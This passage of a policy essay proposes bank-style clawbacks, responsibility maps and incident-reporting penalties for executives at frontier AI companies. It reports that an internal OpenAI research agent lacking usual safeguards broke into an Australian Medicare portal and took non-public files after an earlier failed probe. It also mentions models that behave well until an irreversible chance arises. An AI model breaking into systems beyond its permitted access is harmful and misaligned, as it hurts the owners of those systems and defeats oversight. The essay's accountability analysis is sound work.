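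Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, depends on the company's value. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 parts. To get them all, he must take SpaceX to a market value of $7.5tn and establish a colony of a million people on Mars, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). A second award of 300m shares depends on market value and data centres in space. None of the reported conditions concerns AI safety. Musk already had about 5bn shares, which Fortune (2026) valued at roughly $700bn before SpaceX's listing.

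Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns no shares in the company directly and now calls that a mistake (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He told an interviewer that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" and that he wanted interesting work that would leave a mark.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX (xAI) | OpenAI |
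|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's stake | About $20bn for each founder | About $700bn before the listing | Almost nothing |
| What new share awards depend on | Staying at the company | Market value and projects in space | No direct shareholding |
| Who controls the board | A trust elects the majority | Musk | A nonprofit foundation |
| Listed | Since November 2026 | Since June 2026 | No |

Bank-style rules would suit senior staff better than founders, since much of senior staff's pay comes as shares that vest over several years. But some staff can sell their shares long before the company lists. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6bn of shares to investors. A clawback that covered only unvested awards would not recover that money.

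### Who would take the money back

A clawback works only if someone is willing to enforce it. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's board could therefore be fairly independent of the founders, although Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in a commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

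Musk can elect the whole SpaceX board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so directors he chose would decide whether to reclaim his pay. Fortune (2026) reported that CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, and two New York officials objected to the company's control rules before it listed. SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, so neither needs a fully independent committee to set executives' pay.

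The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held interests in the company worth about $167bn at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation has the power to act against Altman, but he has no shares for it to cancel. It could instead threaten to remove him from his job, which he seems to value more than shares.

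Voting power should be at stake elsewhere too. Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fine would not reduce that power. A stronger rule would suspend a founder's vote after a court or regulator proved that the founder had hidden a serious danger. An outside body would have to enforce it, as the SEC does with section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

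### What deferral would add

Founders already hold nearly all their wealth in shares, so deferring the last 1% for longer would change little. Paying them in more shares could make things worse, because a more capable model may raise the share price at once, while an intrusion by a test agent might barely lower it.

Suppose a head of research has $100m of unvested shares and can skip a month of safety tests to launch early. An early launch would add 2% to the share price but raise the chance of a serious intrusion by five percentage points. An intrusion would take 3% off the price. The table compares her expected gain with that of a founder who holds $20bn of shares, of which $250m are unvested.

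| Expected result of skipping the tests | Head of research | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Gains $1.8m | Gains $369m |
| The board cancels half of unvested shares after an intrusion | Loses $0.6m | Gains $363m |

Malus is enough to change the manager's decision but hardly affects the founder. To deter the founder, the board would need the power to cancel about $7.5bn of shares, more than a third of the founder's stake.

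Founders could place part of their existing shares with an independent trustee, who would release them over several years and cancel a fixed percentage after each defined safety failure. A company can easily attach such terms to new share awards, but founders already own their existing shares, so the scheme would need their consent or a new law. Lawmakers could make participation a condition of keeping special voting rights.

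Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to charity, about $112bn in all, but they can revoke the pledge (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). If $1bn of shares were cancelled, a founder who meant to keep the pledge would lose $200m and charities would lose $800m. The trustee should therefore hold shares that the founder plans to keep.

Senior managers could instead receive part of their pay as a fixed sum that shrinks after safety failures. A deferred award of $50m in cash pays no more when the company's models become more capable, so it gives the manager no extra reason to hurry. Credit Suisse's bond-like awards worked similarly, although their trigger was the bank's rescue. A fixed award would probably work better than deferred shares, provided the company couldn't quietly replace whatever the manager lost.

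The right deferral period is uncertain. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach described below within two months, much sooner than most bad loans come to light. But a company might not learn for years that someone had stolen a model or planted a hidden flaw in it. Four years, the British minimum for bankers, seems a reasonable starting point.

### Triggers that someone can prove

Experts disagree about what is safe, so a rule that took back pay whenever a model was "unsafe" would lead to long disputes. The SEC's clawback rule has a clear trigger, the correction of a company's accounts, but that trigger is unrelated to safety. The rule also excludes shares that vest only with time, as the Amodeis' units do. Three other events would be easier to prove than that a model was unsafe, and more relevant than an accounting error.

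| Trigger | What to prove | Main evidence | What the executive loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety statement | The company made an important false claim about its tests or safeguards, and the executive knew or did not check | Test results and internal messages | Share awards and profits from share sales in the following 12 months |
| Broken published commitment | The company did something that its own policy ruled out | The policy in force that day and the record of the decision | That year's unvested awards |
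| Unreported incident | The company knew of a reportable incident and missed the deadline | The incident log and the time of the notice | 5% of unvested awards for each full week of delay |

The first penalty is modelled on section 304. A founder who sold $280m of shares in the company's listing, after the company lied about a test, would have to return the profit on that sale and that year's awards.

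Companies could avoid the second penalty by promising less, since California's SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards. A regulator could set a minimum list of commitments, such as running certain tests before a release. It could also require 30 days' notice before a company weakens a commitment, so that the company couldn't change its policy on the morning of a launch.

Published commitments already have some legal weight. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is customary. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court held the owner responsible because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A court could similarly treat a voluntary AI safety standard as evidence of reasonable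 practice. Kierans and colleagues also recommend documentation like that required of aircraft software makers, so that outsiders can trace each safety claim to a test.

If a company released a model despite an honestly reported danger, accountability would depend on whether the responsible executive took reasonable steps. Applying that test would require a record of who was responsible for the decision.

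### A map of responsibilities

A frontier AI company could start with four areas.

| Area | Possible holder | What the holder answers for | Key record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Head of research | Safeguards on unreleased models, including what test agents can reach | Approval of each test with internet access |
| Release | Chief executive | Completing the promised tests and deciding whether the results are good enough | Signed decision, with any objections |
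| Security | Head of security | Protecting models from theft and noticing agents that break into other systems | Alerts, and who closed them |
| Incident reporting | Chief lawyer or head of safety | Telling regulators and victims on time | Times of discovery, notice and reply |

The first area needs its own named executive because much of the risk comes before release. Kierans and colleagues warn that a company may use its most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators knowing.

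Job titles don't reliably show who should appear on the responsibility map. According to Gerut, the two Amodeis are the only founders Anthropic counts as executive officers, although other founders hold posts such as chief science officer. A rule limited to executive officers might miss the person who runs training. If a founder can order a release despite the head of safety's objection, the founder should answer for releases, so that no one else is blamed for the founder's decision.

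Each holder would need a precise statement of responsibilities. The statement for training and internal use might make the holder responsible for approving every test in which an agent can reach the internet and for deciding which safeguards the test may switch off, and give them the power to stop it at any time. A duty such as "promoting a culture of safe research" would be useless because nobody could tell afterwards whether the holder had done it.

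### Testing the rules on the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal |
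| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system |

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still said the company had taken "way too long" to come forward, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI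 hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese also told Altman he was disappointed.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered this case. Under the map, the head of research would be the first person asked why an agent without normal safeguards could reach government websites, and who approved that. She would have a good defence if she had limited the agent to a list of approved sites and it had escaped through an unknown flaw, but not if nobody had considered the danger.

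The head of security would have to explain why OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An alert at that point might have prevented the second attempt. Automated monitoring could have looked for agents probing systems they had no permission to enter, though it may be unreasonable to expect staff to spot one intrusion among billions of runs.

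The case against the person responsible for incident reporting looks strongest. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency and then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. With a deadline of three days from discovery, the notice would have been at least 26 days late. Under the schedule above, someone with $20m of unvested awards would lose 15% of them, or $3m, without a court having to decide how much harm the breach had caused.

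Existing law would probably not have produced that result. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California officials, but it defines such incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Altman is not paid in OpenAI shares, so the proposed rules would not have taken any from him. The foundation would have to decide whether the failure was serious enough to affect his job.

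The Australian government was partly responsible for the delay. After OpenAI's email, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. A reporting duty therefore needs a named recipient in government as well as a named sender in the company. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and could adapt the accountability rules it already has for banks.

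The penalty for a late discovery should be light, because OpenAI found the intrusion only by reviewing old runs, and a heavy penalty would discourage such reviews.

### The founder with $5bn

The Medicare breach did little direct damage. For a disaster, even the loss of an entire fortune may be too small a penalty.

Consider a founder with $5bn who can gain another $10bn by releasing a model. If the release causes a disaster, the founder loses everything. Without the release, the founder keeps the $5bn. If p is the probability of disaster, a founder who is indifferent to risk will hold back only when

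15 × (1 − p) < 5,

which means that disaster must be more likely than two in three. In general, the threshold is the possible gain divided by the sum of the gain and the founder's present wealth. A founder with only $1bn would accept up to a 91% chance of disaster for the same $10bn, because there is less to lose.

Most people dislike ruin more than this calculation assumes. The next table shows the threshold for founders who value money differently, assuming each has put $50m out of reach, for example in a relative's name.

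| How the founder values money | Holds back if disaster is more likely than |
|---|---|
| Every extra dollar matters equally | 67% |
| Each doubling of wealth matters about 40% more than the last | 45% |
| Each doubling matters equally | 19% |
| Each doubling matters half as much as the last | 0.7% |

If the penalty took everything, the founders in the last two rows would refuse any risk, however small. Real people don't behave like that, and $50m is still a comfortable fortune. The threshold depends so heavily on the founder's character that a regulator couldn't know in advance whether the penalty would work. People who start AI companies are probably more willing to take risks than most.

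The threshold also depends on how much money the founder has already moved out of the company. If the founder in the third row had protected $500m instead of $50m, the threshold would rise from 19% to 32%. A disaster that ruined the company would make its shares worthless anyway, so recovering the proceeds of past share sales would add more to the deterrent than cancelling the remaining shares.

These thresholds are much too high for the public. If a release would bring other people $100bn of benefits but a disaster would cost them $10tn, the release is worthwhile for them only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. The founder in the third row would release at any chance of disaster up to 19%.

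Motives other than money could move the decision either way. A founder who cares about their legacy may worry much more about being remembered for a disaster than about missing out on the extra $10bn. But the same founder may accept a larger risk to build the most important model first.

### Harm that no company can pay for

AI companies are richer than any founder, but they too would be unable to pay for the worst disasters. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125bn of damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. Anthropic had $131bn on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, just enough to cover Katrina's damage. The pandemic cost almost 15 times the company's market value of $1.1tn, and much of that value would be lost after such a disaster.

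Friedman proposes that the other frontier AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't, in proportion to how risky each one is. Victims would get more money, and each company would have a reason to watch its rivals.

Sharing the bill could also encourage carelessness, because a company might expect others to pay. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. That seems enough to keep the company careful, since it would be bankrupt before the others paid. Sharing the bill would have a weaker effect on executives, because it would reach them mainly through their companies' share prices, and none of them controls what a rival does.

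Authorities can avoid much of the problem by acting before any harm occurs. In the $5bn example, inspectors might check each release and have an 80% chance of catching a company that has skipped required tests, in which case they would block the release and fine the founder. Blocking releases would cut the founder's expected gain from skipping the tests from $10bn to $2bn, so a fine of more than $2.5bn would make skipping them unprofitable on average. That is still an enormous fine, half the founder's wealth, but the amount needed doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is. If better inspections raised the chance of detection to 95%, the fine would only need to exceed about $530m.

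This is one reason van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation over civil lawsuits if they had to pick one. They would still keep lawsuits, because courts can judge situations that regulators did not anticipate.

### Objections

The worst catastrophe might leave nobody to impose a penalty. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%, and reports that Dario Amodei estimates the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. An executive who believes that everyone's life is at stake and carries on anyway is unlikely to stop for fear of a fine. Authorities can collect penalties for skipped tests and false statements while the company is still operating, but these won't change the mind of someone who sincerely thinks that building the technology is safer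 than leaving it to others.

Many AI leaders think AI will be built even if they don't build it. Musk has said that he held back on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone, although a month later it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A law covering every company that sells in the United States would keep careful executives from losing ground to careless domestic rivals, but foreign companies that don't need American customers could carry on. This competition is a good argument for precise rules that hardly slow anyone down, such as honest reporting. It counts more heavily against penalties that would stop a company from building a model at all.

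Managers may also hide warnings that could later be used against them. To discourage this, the rules could lighten penalties for prompt reporting and let a manager who passes a warning upwards in writing keep her pay if her superiors ignore it. The warning would then protect its sender and put its recipient at risk. Some managers would send warnings about everything, much as Korean safety staff produced too much paperwork, and the few important ones might get lost.

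Harm from AI can be very hard to trace. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Poor tracing removes the deterrent in the $5bn example. If investigators could link only half of all disasters to the founder, and the founder kept the full $15bn after the others, even the certainty of a disaster would not deter a founder who was indifferent to risk. Penalties for missing records and late reports depend much less on tracing, because the evidence is inside the company, although an inspector has to be able to see it.

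Britain's Senior Managers Regime relies on regulators who can refuse to approve a manager, and the United States has no such licensing body for AI executives. A company could still draw up a map of each executive's responsibilities and file it with the California officials who already receive reports under SB 53. Prosecutors could use the map to identify who was responsible. But without an approval process, no regulator would check beforehand that the named person had the skill or authority for the job, and a ban from the industry would be hard to enforce.

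Finally, the company or an insurer may pay the executive's fine. SpaceX warns investors in its *S-1/A* that it relies on its own funds to cover losses from cyber incidents, so its shareholders would bear those costs. Shareholders could also bear an executive's personal penalty if the company reimbursed it. An AI version of the SEC's ban on indemnification should also bar executives from buying their own insurance, and companies from making up the loss with new shares. The ban on new shares would be the hardest to enforce against a founder who chooses the board, because the board could always give another official reason for a generous award.

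### Repeated failures and irreversible ones

The bank tools are most likely to work on small, frequent failures, such as intrusions by test agents, late reports or skipped checks, because no single penalty has to be very large. If a careless manager causes four extra incidents a year and the company traces half of them to her, a $1m penalty for each traced incident would cost her $2m a year on average, more than a $1.5m bonus for working faster. She would also see colleagues lose money, which makes the threat believable, and the board could raise the penalty if incidents continued.

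When failures are frequent, researchers can also measure whether the rules work. If one country introduced the rules before another, a difference-in-differences study could compare how the rate at which companies' AI agents broke into outside systems changed in each country. Researchers would have to get the counts from victims or independent monitors, because the rules would also change how much companies report.

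Reducing small failures may lower the risk of a large one when both have the same cause. An agent that can reach a Medicare website because nobody restricted its internet access might also be able to reach a power company. But a dangerous model could behave well until it had a chance to do something irreversible. A company with a clean record would then be no safer than the others, and its managers would have lost no pay.

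Adjusting the penalty after an irreversible disaster would be too late, and even the largest possible fine may deter too little. When releasing a model carries that kind of risk, it makes more sense to require advance permission from people who gain nothing from the release. The named executive would submit the evidence and answer personally for its accuracy, but someone else would make the final decision.
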